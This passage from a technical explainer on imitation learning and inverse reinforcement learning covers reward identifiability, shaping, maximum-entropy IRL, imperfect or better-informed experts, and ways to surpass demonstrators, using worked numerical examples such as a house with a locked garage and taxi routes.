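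Rajaraman and colleagues show that MIMIC-MD tolerates small errors. If the policy it chooses is within ε of the best possible match, the bound on its shortfall grows by ε. Slightly wrong dynamics lead to such an ε, but they don't calculate how large it is for a given simulator. Even with a useless simulator, the shortfall is at most on the order of SH²/N, because MIMIC-MD still clones the expert from half of the demonstrations.

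A learner that only matches totals has no such protection. If the simulator's brakes are better than the car's, the learner can choose a following distance that gives as many near misses in the simulator as the expert had, but many more on the road. Searching over many policies can make this worse, since some policies will match the expert only because the simulator is wrong.

The designer can easily test a simulator on the demonstrations by running the expert's recorded actions through it and comparing its predictions with what happened next. But this tests only the actions the expert took, and MIMIC-MD needs the dynamics mainly for states that the recordings hardly cover.

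The same limitation applies to dynamics that a program learns from the demonstrations. Some robot systems first predict a video of the future and then infer an action that fits it. Yu (2026), in *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, proves that with unlimited demonstrations and ideal training, such a system ends up with the same policy as cloning. If the expert turns left at a junction in 90% of the recordings, the system predicts the left-hand road 90% of the time and then turns left to match. Predicting video may still help a robot learn the expert's policy from limited data.

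To gain more from the dynamics, a learner has to predict what would happen if it took another action, such as turning right, and compare the results. If the expert never turned right, the recordings don't show what would happen. Yu constructs a family of two-action problems in which every learner that has only demonstrations, however many, does badly on at least one problem. Trying the informative action once removes the loss.

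Recordings can also mislead about actions the expert did take. Suppose a driver brakes early whenever the road looks icy, and the recordings don't show the ice. Braking then often comes just before a skid, and a model fitted to these recordings would predict that braking causes skids. Recording the road surface would solve this, and so would test runs in which the car brakes at random moments.

The effect of a language model's own tokens is known exactly, so errors like these arise only in predicting what someone else will write. If the model is trained in conversation with a simulated user who never gets impatient, it can match the expert's results in every training conversation, yet real users may still leave after its third long reply.

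## Inferring the reward behind the expert's behaviour

Cloning and feature matching give the learner only a policy. A learner that knows the expert's reward can also replan when the dynamics change, for example when a road closes. Arora and Doshi (2018) note in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even a change in transition noise can make a policy unusable, while the reward still applies.

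Economists infer people's preferences for the same reason. Robert Lucas argued in 1976 that people make decisions differently when a government changes its rules, so their behaviour under the old rules is a poor guide to their behaviour under the new ones. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) gives the example of Denmark, which has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars. The tax had hardly varied, so past records could not show how people would respond to a lower one. Gillingham and colleagues used car owners' choices under the high tax to infer their preferences, then simulated the effects of other taxes. Their model predicted that a lower tax on new cars and a higher one on fuel would make most people better off, raise more revenue and reduce CO₂ emissions.

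A reward can also explain behaviour. Two drivers may both keep to the right lane, one to let others pass and the other to be near the exit. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) mention that IRL can be used to find out what a natural system is optimising.

Both uses need the expert's actual reward, and many other rewards usually fit the same behaviour.

### The condition for an optimal expert

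Ng and Russell worked out exactly which rewards make an observed policy optimal. They assume that the dynamics are known, that the reward depends only on the state, and that the expert always takes the same action in the same state. The expert's action can be labelled a₁ in every state. For each action a, let P_a be the matrix whose row for state s lists the probabilities of the next states after taking a in s. R lists the reward of each state, and V lists the expert's value from each state onwards. The derivation, which Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, sets out in lecture slides, has three steps:

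1. The value of a state is its reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so V = R + γP_a₁V. Solving for V gives V = (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R, where I is the identity matrix. The inverse exists because γ is less than 1.
2. The expert's policy is optimal exactly when no other action would be better in any state. This means R + γP_a₁V ≥ R + γP_aV for every action a, which simplifies to P_a₁V ≥ P_aV.
3. Substituting for V gives (P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0, in every state and for every action a other than a₁.

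The dynamics enter this condition directly. P_a describes the results of actions the expert never took, so a learner with only recordings of the expert could not write the condition down.

Suppose a robot watches a person who starts each morning in a hall with doors to a kitchen, a lounge and a garage. The garage is locked, so trying its door leaves the person in the hall. Anyone who enters a room stays there, and γ = 0.9. The person always goes to the kitchen. Ng and Russell's condition then reduces to

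R(kitchen) ≥ R(lounge) and R(kitchen) ≥ R(hall).

The hall's reward appears because trying the locked door means spending another step in the hall. The garage's reward does not appear because no action leads there. If the hall's reward is 0, the rewards (kitchen 1, lounge 0, garage 0) and (kitchen 1, lounge 0, garage 2) therefore fit the expert's behaviour equally well.

A reward of zero everywhere also fits, whatever the expert does. It turns every inequality into 0 ≥ 0, so every policy is optimal.

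### Margin and simplicity

Ng and Russell suggested two criteria for choosing among the rewards that fit. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, the expert's action should beat the next best action by a wide margin, and the rewards should be small, preferably zero in most states. The learner maximises

Σₛ [Q(s, a₁) − largest Q(s, a) among the other actions] − λ Σₛ |R(s)|,

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking action a in state s and then following the expert, and λ sets the strength of the preference for simple rewards. The learner also needs a limit on the size of each reward, since otherwise it could widen the margin forever by multiplying all the rewards. This is a linear programme, which standard software solves efficiently.

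Suppose each reward in the house must lie between −1 and 1. For any λ between 0 and 0.9, the best choice is 1 for the kitchen, −1 for the hall and 0 for the lounge and the garage. If λ is above 0.9, the penalty outweighs the margin and the best choice is 0 everywhere.

These criteria give a single answer, but the person's behaviour doesn't support all of it. The hall gets −1 because that makes going to the kitchen look better than trying the locked door, though nothing suggests that the person dislikes the hall. The garage gets 0 because any other number would increase the penalty without widening the margin. Ng and Russell themselves call the criteria heuristics.

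The condition also handles inconsistent behaviour badly. If the person goes to the lounge on one morning in a hundred, both choices can be optimal only if the two rooms have the same reward, and equal rewards don't explain why the person chose the other room on the other 99 mornings. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey point out in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that a later margin method has trouble when no single policy is much better than all the others, which often happens with noisy data.

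### An expert who usually chooses well

Maximum-entropy IRL assumes that the expert is more likely to choose better actions, but may choose any of them. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, in a 2008 paper with the same title, introduced it. When the dynamics are deterministic, the probability of a run τ is

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Z,

where f(τ) lists the run's feature totals, w lists the reward weights, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each additional unit of reward makes a run e times (about 2.7 times) as likely.

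The formula comes from the principle of maximum entropy. Many distributions over runs match the expert's average feature totals, and the principle selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond those totals. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) derives the method by penalizing each feature's mismatch with the expert. The sizes of these penalties are the reward weights.

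To fit the weights, the learner makes the recorded runs as probable as it can. The logarithm of a run's probability is w·f(τ) − log Z, and the slope of log Z with respect to w is the model's average feature totals. Averaged over the recordings, the gradient is therefore

expert's average feature totals − learner's average feature totals.

Suppose a taxi driver has three routes to the station. The learner records each route's time, in tens of minutes, and its number of tolls, and starts with a weight of zero on each.

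| Route | Time | Tolls | Driver's choices | Learner at the start | Learner after one update |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorway | 2 | 1 | 60% | 33.3% | 57.3% |
| Main road | 3 | 0 | 30% | 33.3% | 26.6% |
| Back streets | 4 | 0 | 10% | 33.3% | 16.1% |

The driver averages 2.5 units of time and 0.6 tolls, and the learner averages 3 and 0.33. The gradient is (−0.5, 0.27), so with a step size of 1 these become the new weights. The motorway now scores 2 × (−0.5) + 0.27 = −0.73, the main road −1.5 and the back streets −2. The last column gives the exponential of each score divided by the sum of the exponentials. The learner's averages are now 2.59 and 0.57, already close to the driver's.

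After this update, the learner's weight on tolls is positive, because the toll is on the fast road. Further updates make it negative. The weights settle at −1.10 for ten minutes and −0.41 for a toll, where the learner's choices match the driver's exactly. The driver therefore treats a toll as equivalent to about 3.7 minutes. If the updates had stopped early, the learner would have driven similarly but with the wrong reward weights.

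Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey applied the method to more than 100,000 miles of GPS records from taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, with features such as road type and number of lanes. The model recommended routes that used some of the drivers' tricks for avoiding traffic. Rawat and Rust describe a much larger application to Google Maps, with a reward with 360 million parameters fitted to 110 million trips. This reward improved a measure of route quality by 16–24%.

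Listing every run is impossible in most problems, so the learner uses the dynamics instead. Rawat and Rust describe each round as follows:

1. Work backwards to compute Q and V for the current weights. V(s) = β log Σₐ exp(Q(s, a)/β), where β measures the expert's randomness. The policy takes action a with probability exp((Q(s, a) − V(s))/β).
2. Work forwards from the starting states to compute how often this policy reaches each state, and add up its features.
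3. Change the weights in the direction of the expert's totals minus the learner's.

Ziebart and colleagues corrected the maximum entropy model for random dynamics in 2010. Suppose a traveller can take a train, which always stops at the same platform, or a bus, which stops on either side of a square with equal probability. The traveller has no preference between any of these outcomes. There are three possible runs, two of them by bus. Maximising the entropy of whole runs makes all three equally likely, so the model predicts that the traveller takes the bus two times out of three, just because its result is less predictable. Gleave and Toyer explain that this biases the model towards risky actions. The 2010 version maximises "causal entropy", which counts only the randomness in the expert's choices, so the bus and the train are equally likely.

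Economists have used almost the same formula since the 1980s, but they interpret it differently. In their models, people always choose what is best for them, but the researcher sees only some of their reasons. For example, someone who sometimes goes to the lounge may do so when the sun is shining there. Rawat and Rust show that, under a standard assumption about these hidden reasons, the choice probabilities are the same as in maximum-entropy IRL. We therefore can't tell from a good fit whether the expert is choosing at random or responding to something missing from the recordings.

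### What unlimited data leaves open

Even unlimited recordings of the expert cannot fully determine the reward. The simplest uncertainty is about scale, because multiplying every reward by ten leaves the same policies optimal. For an expert who follows the maximum-entropy rule, multiplying both the rewards and β by ten leaves every choice probability unchanged, so the recordings determine the rewards only relative to β.

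Potential-based shaping is a less obvious source of ambiguity. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. The additions over a run are

γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) + γ(γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)) + γ²(γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)) + …

Everything cancels except −Φ(s₀), which the expert can't influence. The change therefore has no effect on which policy is best.

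In the house, let Φ be 10 for the kitchen and 0 elsewhere. Under the original reward, the person gets 1 for every step in the kitchen, so going there is worth 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 9. Shaping adds 9 for entering the kitchen and subtracts 1 for every step of staying. The new reward is 9 for arriving and nothing afterwards, so going there is still worth 9. We therefore can't tell from watching the person's mornings whether they like being in the kitchen or getting there.

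Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe every reward that fits an expert who follows the maximum-entropy rule. If the reward may depend on the state and action, and β is known, then each choice of a function v over states gives exactly one such reward:

R(s, a) = β log π(a|s) + v(s) − γE[v(s′)].

The house has four states and three actions, so this reward consists of 12 numbers. The policy has two independent probabilities per state, eight in all, which leaves four numbers undetermined, namely the four values of v.

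Setting v to zero leaves β log π(a|s), the same reward that makes IRL equivalent to cloning. Rawat and Rust point out that this reward fits the data perfectly. But it scores actions only by how likely the expert is to take them, so it doesn't explain the expert's behaviour and can fail when the environment changes. If someone swapped the kitchen and the lounge, the reward would still be higher for the door that used to lead to the kitchen.

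A perfectly optimal expert reveals even less about the reward. If it always chooses the kitchen over the lounge, we learn that the kitchen is at least as good, but the lounge could be worth 0.9 or −1,000.

Rewards are even harder to infer for states that the expert cannot reach. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows that recorded runs do not constrain the rewards of unreachable transitions, even if the expert sometimes tries every action. In maximum-entropy IRL, if the garage has its own weight, the gradient for that weight is always 0 − 0, so the weight keeps its starting value. If the reward is a neural network, its output for the garage depends on how the network generalises from the other rooms.

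### When the garage opens

If someone unlocks the garage, the kitchen is still best under the reward (kitchen 1, lounge 0, garage 0), but the garage is better under (1, 0, 2). A learner that plans with the second reward when the first is true goes to the garage and collects 0 instead of 9. If it plans with the first when the second is true, it goes to the kitchen and collects 9 instead of 18. Watching the expert on more mornings with the garage locked would not have helped the learner tell the two rewards apart.

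A much smaller change in the dynamics can cause a similar problem if the reward may depend on the next state as well as the current state and action. Braking hard with a lorry close behind had a 97% chance of slowing down safely and a 3% chance of a collision. The table shows three reward functions that give braking the same average reward under those probabilities.

| Reward for slowing safely | Reward for a collision | Average with a 3% risk | Average with a 50% risk |
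|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −100 | −3 | −50 |
| −3 | −3 | −3 | −3 |
| −6 | 94 | −3 | 44 |

An expert acts the same way under any of these rewards, because only the average affects the choice. On an icy road where braking causes a collision 50% of the time, the third reward makes braking attractive because it assigns 94 to a collision. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the transition probabilities differ between the old and new environments, a reward can fit the old data perfectly and still have any average in the new environment. This is impossible if the reward depends only on the current state and action.

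Shaping is harmless under new dynamics as long as the learner calculates it from the state it reaches and keeps the same γ. It causes problems when the learner instead records an average over the old transitions. The learner might store the 9 for arriving in the kitchen as a reward for using the kitchen door. If the rooms then swap places, it still receives 9 for going through that door, even though the door now leads to the lounge.

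GAIL can fail when the dynamics change, because its classifier compares state visits that depend on the training dynamics. In 2018, Fu and colleagues proposed adversarial IRL (AIRL), which splits the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. Rawat and Rust describe a test in which Fu and colleagues used a simulated four-legged ant with two legs disabled. The ant trained with GAIL failed completely, while one that used AIRL's reward learned to crawl. AIRL's guarantee requires deterministic dynamics and a reward that depends only on the state, so the result does not show that learned rewards transfer in general.

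### Ways to reduce the ambiguity

The best remedy is usually to watch the expert under different dynamics. If the garage is unlocked one morning and an optimal expert still goes to the kitchen, we can rule out (1, 0, 2). Cao and colleagues prove that, for experts who follow the maximum-entropy rule, two environments can determine the reward up to an added constant if their transitions or discount factors differ enough.

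A change in γ can show whether the person likes arriving in the kitchen or being there. Suppose β is 3. With γ = 0.9, either reward makes the kitchen worth 9 more than the lounge, so the person chooses it e³ ≈ 20 times as often. If γ falls to 0.5 and the reward is for being in the kitchen, the kitchen is worth only 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1 more, and the person should choose it about 1.4 times as often as the lounge. If the person instead gets 9 for arriving, the ratio stays at about 20.

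According to *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022), two environments still leave the reward ambiguous if shaping it one way in the first and another way in the second can produce the same result. Cao and colleagues note that two nearly identical environments may satisfy the theorem's conditions but give unreliable answers, because small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward.

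More experts can make up for this. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies experts who share a reward but act in different environments. Rawat and Rust report that sufficiently varied transitions guarantee transfer even when the reward remains partly unknown.

It also helps to know how random the expert's choices are. If the person chooses the kitchen 20 times as often as the lounge and β is 3, the difference in value is 3 × log 20, or about 9. A person who never chooses the lounge reveals only which room is better. Skalse and colleagues find that the same is true of comparisons between runs. A judge who makes more mistakes when two runs are close in value reveals how far apart they are, while a perfect judge reveals only their order. These estimates depend heavily on having the right model of the mistakes. If β is actually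 6, for example, the difference in value between the two rooms is about 18.

A third remedy is to consider fewer rewards. If the reward can depend only on the room, it can't include a bonus for arriving. Economists often assume that they know the reward of one "anchor" action in every state. This supplies one number per state, exactly as many as Cao's theorem leaves undetermined. In a study of serialised fiction that Rawat and Rust discuss, Lee and colleagues (2026) assume that a reader who stops reading gets zero reward from then on, which lets them separate enjoyment of the current episode from anticipation of the next.

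Such assumptions can be wrong without any sign in the data. Rawat and Rust call the anchor assumption "far from innocuous". If some readers are relieved to stop, the model can still fit every choice they made but mispredict what they will do when prices change.

A deadline can give similar information. At the last step, the expert's choice depends only on the immediate reward and any known reward given at the end. Comparing this choice with earlier ones shows how much future rewards affected them. Cao and colleagues prove that this comparison determines the reward up to a constant if the reward stays the same over time, the expert can reach every state, and the available actions lead to sufficiently different patterns of visits to states.

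Limiting the reward to weighted features helps only if the features vary. If each of the taxi driver's routes had exactly one toll, the gradient for tolls would always be zero, and no number of trips would reveal their weight. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour use the curvature of the IRL loss to identify the combinations of weights that the data can determine.

The learner can also keep every reward that fits instead of choosing one. Metelli and colleagues introduced this approach in 2021, and *Offline Inverse RL* describes it as finding the "feasible set" and postponing the choice. Bayesian IRL also gives each reward a probability, but Gleave and Toyer note that it has worked only in fairly simple environments. A learner that has to act in a new environment without collecting more data needs a rule for choosing among the remaining rewards, a problem that *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement*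 (2025) takes up. In the house, a cautious rule would choose the kitchen, since the garage could be much worse. But if the garage is worth 2, this rule gives up half of the possible return.

### Which uses tolerate the ambiguity

Whether the ambiguity matters depends on what the designer wants to do with the reward.

| Use | Does it tolerate the ambiguity? |
|---|---|
| Finding the best policy in the expert's environment, from the same starting states | Yes, if the inferred reward makes only the expert's best actions optimal, which rules out zero everywhere |
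| Comparing two imperfect policies in that environment | Not if the expert was always optimal. Yes if the expert followed the maximum-entropy rule with a known β, because shaping changes both policies' values equally |
| Adding another goal, such as a penalty for energy use | Only if the scale of the reward is known |
| Planning from states the expert could not reach | No |
| Planning under new dynamics | Not in general |
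| Explaining what the expert wants | Only for features of the reward shared by every reward that fits |

The first row covers most imitation learning, where a designer can ignore much of this ambiguity. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most kinds of data determine the reward well enough to compute an optimal policy in the same environment. But they assume unlimited data and a correct model of how the expert chooses, and neither assumption is realistic.

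Rewards that fit the expert's behaviour can still lead to the same behaviour when the dynamics change. If someone locks the lounge instead of unlocking the garage, the kitchen remains a best choice under every state reward that satisfies Ng and Russell's condition, since removing an option the expert never took can't make the kitchen worse. Rawat and Rust cite work by Kalouptsidi and colleagues showing that important classes of predictions about changed environments are the same for every reward that fits the expert's behaviour. A designer can simulate the planned change with several very different rewards from the feasible set. If they all lead to the same behaviour, the choice among them probably doesn't matter. If one sends the robot to the garage and another to the kitchen, the designer should unlock the garage and watch the expert before letting the robot decide.

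## When the expert errs, knows more or can be surpassed

Watching the expert in a changed house helps the learner identify the reward only if the learner knows how well the expert chooses. A person who goes to the kitchen every morning may like the kitchen, or may want the lounge but keep taking the wrong door.

### Telling goals from mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward R and a planner p, a rule that turns any reward into a policy. The planner contains all of the person's skill and bias. The learner can observe only the result, p(R), and many pairs of planner and reward give the same result. Three of them fit the person in the house:

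| Planner | Reward | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the best option | R: kitchen 1, everything else 0 | Goes to the kitchen |
| Anti-rational: takes the worst option | −R: kitchen −1, everything else 0 | Goes to the kitchen |
| Rule-follower: goes to the kitchen whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Goes to the kitchen |

A robot that inferred the first explanation would keep the path to the kitchen clear. One that inferred the second would lock the kitchen door, and one that inferred the third would have no reason to do either.

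Unlocking the garage could settle some of the ambiguity if the expert were perfect, but here it settles none of it. If the person now goes to the garage, they could be a rational planner who prefers it to the kitchen, an anti-rational planner who likes it less, or a rule-follower with a longer rule.

Scientists often deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation, and argue that this doesn't help:

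1. Applying the planner to the reward gives the policy. No pair that fits can therefore be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy itself.
2. The rule-follower is that program plus a line that sets the reward to zero, so it is among the shortest explanations possible.
3. The anti-rational pair is the rational pair with two minus signs added, so the two are about equally long.

An explanation that people would accept has to specify how much each bias distorts each choice. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. If such details add 50 bits to the explanation, a learner that halves an explanation's weight for every bit gives it about 10⁻¹⁵ times the weight of the rule-follower explanation.

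Armstrong and Mindermann prove the three numbered steps for programming languages that can express simple operations briefly. They only conjecture that the sensible explanation is longer. The minus signs are a problem even without the conjecture, because a learner that gives R and −R equal weight has an expected reward of zero whatever it does.

A learner that only copies the person can ignore this problem, because it needs the policy but not the reasons for it. The problem arises when the learner tries to do what the person wanted instead of what they did.

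### Assumptions and other evidence

Maximum-entropy IRL avoids the problem by assuming that people choose better actions more often, which rules out the anti-rational planner and the rule-follower. But people also repeat mistakes. Suppose someone underestimates how long the journey to work takes and leaves too late on nine mornings out of ten. With the expert's randomness β set to 1, the learner infers that leaving late is worth log 9, or about 2.2 units, more than leaving on time, and more mornings like these make that estimate more certain.

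A better assumption would describe the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work by Evans and colleagues, who infer people's preferences together with specific biases, such as short-sighted planning. One can also study how a person plans on tasks where the reward is known. If the same person still leaves late when paid to arrive on time, the lateness is probably a mistake, provided that the person makes the same kind of mistake in both settings. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions "normative" because observations alone can't justify them. People often agree about each other's mistakes, so they must share assumptions of this kind.

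Examining how the expert makes decisions internally can also help identify the reward. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice has an excellent hand, but Bob is playing with great confidence, and she calls. She may want the money and have judged from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. These opposite rewards lead to the same call. Reading Alice's decision procedure would show which estimate she used, but only if the reader knows which part represents the cards and which represents Bob's behaviour, which is hard to know in a brain.

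Asking people what they want is easier, but it requires assuming that they know and say it. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that people's reports of their own values change with the order of the questions.

### Several experts who are all imperfect

A designer may not know what mistakes the experts make but still have some idea of how costly they are. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, use this knowledge directly. The designer declares a limit εₖ for each demonstrator k, and the learner keeps every reward that satisfies

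(best achievable return) − (return of demonstrator k) ≤ εₖ, for every k.

Suppose two taxi drivers can take a motorway, which takes 20 minutes and has a toll, or a main road, which takes 30 minutes. Paying the toll is as bad as w extra minutes of driving. Anna always takes the motorway and Ben always takes the main road, and the designer assumes that neither choice is more than 4 minutes worse than the best one. Anna's trip is as bad as 20 + w minutes, which can be at most 34, so w is at most 14. Ben's 30 minutes can be at most 4 more than 20 + w, so w is at least 6. The drivers' conflicting choices therefore narrow w to between 6 and 14, even though at least one driver is making a mistake unless w is exactly 10.

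Each new demonstrator can only shrink the set of rewards. The true reward stays in the set if the declared limits are correct, but the learner may discard it if they are too strict. For example, if w is really 12, Anna loses 2 minutes per trip, and a limit of 1 minute would wrongly put w between 9 and 11. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that designers may not know the limits, and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them while checking performance.

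A reward that is the same everywhere satisfies every constraint, so the learner picks, from the rewards that satisfy them all, one under which the demonstrators outperform a clearly worse policy, such as acting at random, by the largest margin.

Kim and colleagues tested this on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals. Each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal and walked as if the others did not exist. The researchers then scored the truly best policy under the inferred reward and measured how far it fell short of the optimum for that reward. With one demonstrator, the shortfall was 0.389 for their method and 0.564 for a maximum-entropy method. With 20 demonstrators, it was 0.043 and 0.550. The maximum-entropy method barely improved because it gives high rewards to whatever is frequent, and although every portal now had an expert, most of the data still showed demonstrators walking past any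 given portal.

They found a similar pattern with a small language model that had to solve arithmetic problems by calling five tools. Each of up to five demonstrators used one tool correctly and made incorrect calls to the others. The new method scored a correct answer above one with at most one error 70% of the time on average, compared with 32% for the maximum-entropy method. Chance would give 50%, so the maximum-entropy method had learned to prefer common mistakes. These demonstrators were artificial, and each was fully reliable with one tool. Demonstrators who all had the same weakness would not correct each other's mistakes.

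### What the expert sees and the learner doesn't

An expert may also look careless while using information that the recordings leave out. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of driving data collected by drones above a motorway. The driver can see the brake lights of the car in front, but the drones don't record them. Suppose the front car brakes half of the time, and the driver slows down when it brakes and speeds up when it doesn't. The driver always keeps the right distance and earns the full reward.

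Without the brake lights, a clone learns only that the driver speeds up half the time. It speeds up at random, keeps the right distance half the time, and earns half the reward. More recordings or a larger network would not improve this.

Estimating the effects of actions from the recordings doesn't help either. Such estimates can be misleading, as when unrecorded ice makes braking seem to cause skids. In the recordings, speeding up and slowing down both always led to the right distance, so every policy looks as good as the driver's. The learner could therefore choose to always speed up, which also gets half of the reward.

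A learner that knows the true dynamics can at least detect the problem by simulating both cases. It will find that none of its policies keeps the right distance more than half the time, while the expert always does. When no policy can reach the expert's totals, the expert probably sees or can do something that the learner can't. The best remedy is usually to record what the expert saw, for instance with a camera in the car.

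Language models can have the same problem. Suppose a support worker looks up an order and writes that the parcel left on Tuesday. A model trained to copy such replies without seeing the orders learns to name a day anyway.

### Choosing what to copy from

Cloning may still work when some information has to stay hidden, given the right inputs. Bareinboim and colleagues use a causal diagram, in which arrows show what influences what, including hidden causes. Their "imitation backdoor" condition requires, for each action, either that the chosen inputs block every path by which a common cause could link the action to the result, or that later actions make the action's effect irrelevant.

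More inputs can make a clone perform worse. Suppose a driver is late on half of all days and speeds whenever she is late. Ice covers the road on half of all days, independently of her being late, and she never notices it. She crashes whenever she speeds on ice, so on 25% of days. A dispatcher, whose log she never reads, writes "delay" whenever she is late or the road is icy. A clone that ignores the log speeds on half of all days, regardless of ice, and also crashes on 25% of days. A clone that uses the log learns to speed on two thirds of "delay" days and never on other days. Every icy day is a "delay" day, so this clone crashes on ½ × ⅔ ≈ 33% of days, even though it predicts her actions better than the first clone.

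Bareinboim and colleagues compared ways of choosing a clone's inputs in 10,000 random models for each of four diagrams. In the three diagrams where the condition could be met, clones that followed it differed from the expert's average result by 0.04% to 0.05%. Clones that used every available variable, or only the observed variables that directly influenced the expert, differed by up to 0.27%. These differences are small on average, but the loss can be large in a particular case, as in the brake-light example. In the fourth diagram, no choice of inputs met the condition, so no clone was guaranteed to match the expert.

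The method can also restrict IRL to safe inputs. Its weakness is that someone must draw the diagram correctly, including unrecorded causes.

In *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Benac, Hüyük and colleagues ask instead how much information might be missing. In their example, doctors give treatment A to the 25% of patients with low blood pressure and treatment B to everyone else. If the records leave out blood pressure, an analyst using standard IRL concludes that B is better and that doctors choose the wrong treatment a quarter of the time.

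The method first fits one reward to all the records. It then holds that reward fixed and searches for the smallest adjustment to each patient's reward that makes the doctors' actions look nearly optimal. A large adjustment suggests that a lot is missing. In navigation tests, the average adjustment was 1.1 to 1.2 when one hidden choice of direction affected the route, and 2.7 when there were two independent hidden choices.

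With real intensive-care records, the adjustment was 13.7 when the method was given only the time, and 5.6 when it was given all the recorded features. Adding features that carried little information about the treatment hardly changed the adjustment. Agreement with the doctors' actions also rose from 63% to 89% with all the features, but this is weaker evidence, because separate adjustments for each patient would improve the fit anyway. The method also assumes the doctors were right. If some were making mistakes, it would count those mistakes as missing information.

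### Experts with different abilities

A learner that can't perform the expert's actions can try to match the expert's results instead, but it may be unable to match those either. Suppose an expert courier takes 20 minutes with no close passes, while a slower robot can take either 30 minutes with no close passes or 24 minutes with one. Feature matching by straight-line distance selects the 24-minute trip, because (24, 1) is about 4.1 from (20, 0) while (30, 0) is 10 away. But if avoiding a close pass is worth 20 minutes, the 24-minute trip counts as 44 minutes, and the 30-minute trip is better. When an exact match is impossible, the learner needs the reward weights to know which differences matter.

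*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives an example where the expert's best action differs in kind from the learner's. A person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. The person values a paperclip at θ and a staple at 1 − θ.

If θ is 0.52, the person does best by making two paperclips, which are worth 1.04, while one of each is worth 1. The robot does best by making 50 of each, which are worth 50, while 90 paperclips are worth 46.8. So the robot should not make only paperclips, even though it has the same reward function as the person.

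To use the example properly, the robot has to infer the reward from what the person could have done, then plan with what it can do itself. If it assumed that the person could also have made 90 paperclips, it might conclude from the two on the table that the person hardly wants any.

### Doing better than the expert

To surpass an expert, a learner needs some information about which of the expert's actions were good. In Syed and Schapire's game, this information comes from a designer who knows whether each feature is desirable. In a version of the motorway example by Bareinboim and colleagues, the driver keeps the right distance 90% of the time and gets it wrong the other 10%. A learner that clones the driver reproduces these mistakes, but one that knows only that keeping the right distance is good can keep it every time.

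A ranking of demonstrations can provide similar information without a list of features. Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, train a network to give each state a reward r(s), so that the total over a better run exceeds the total over a worse one. For two runs i and j, the model says that j is better with probability

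exp(Σⱼ r) / (exp(Σᵢ r) + exp(Σⱼ r)),

where each sum covers the states of one run. The learner then optimises this reward by reinforcement learning.

Suppose three drives to the same place took 40, 35 and 30 minutes, and someone ranks the shortest best. A reward of −1 per minute explains the ranking, giving the 30-minute drive a 99.3% chance of being ranked above the 35-minute one. It also implies that a 25-minute drive would be better, although none of the three drives was that fast. A single ranked pair rules out a reward of zero everywhere, because that reward can't explain any ranking.

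In tests on simulated robots and Atari games, Brown and colleagues report that the learner often did more than twice as well as the best demonstration. The method still worked when the ranking contained errors, and it could also learn from a novice's improving runs by ranking later ones as better. For the robots, though, the rankings came from the true reward, which an MDP\R doesn't provide. The extrapolation can also go wrong if the faster drivers followed other cars more closely, because the ranking then fits "closer is better" as well as it fits "faster is better". Ranking a fast drive with tailgating below a slower one without it would correct this.

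### Averaging out mistakes

A learner can sometimes surpass its experts without any rankings if the experts make different mistakes. Suppose 40% of chess players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% divide evenly among six worse moves. A model that copies these frequencies plays the best move 40% of the time, but it would play that move every time if it always chose its most probable move.

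Language models have a setting for this, called the temperature. At temperature τ, the usual method raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to add up to 1. At τ = 0.5, the best move's share rises from 40% to 0.16/(0.16 + 6 × 0.01), or about 73%, and near zero it approaches 100%. A low temperature therefore works like a majority vote among the players. If the most common move is a mistake, a low temperature makes things worse, because the model then makes that mistake almost every time.

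Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, prove that a model that exactly reproduces the average of its experts' choices can't beat the best of them, so any improvement in their setting has to come from sampling at a lower temperature. They tested this with chess models of 50 million parameters, trained to predict the next character in records of human games. The models saw neither the board nor the players' ratings. They trained three models, each only on games by players rated up to a cap of 1000, 1300 or 1500. Each model played 300 games against three levels of the chess program Stockfish.

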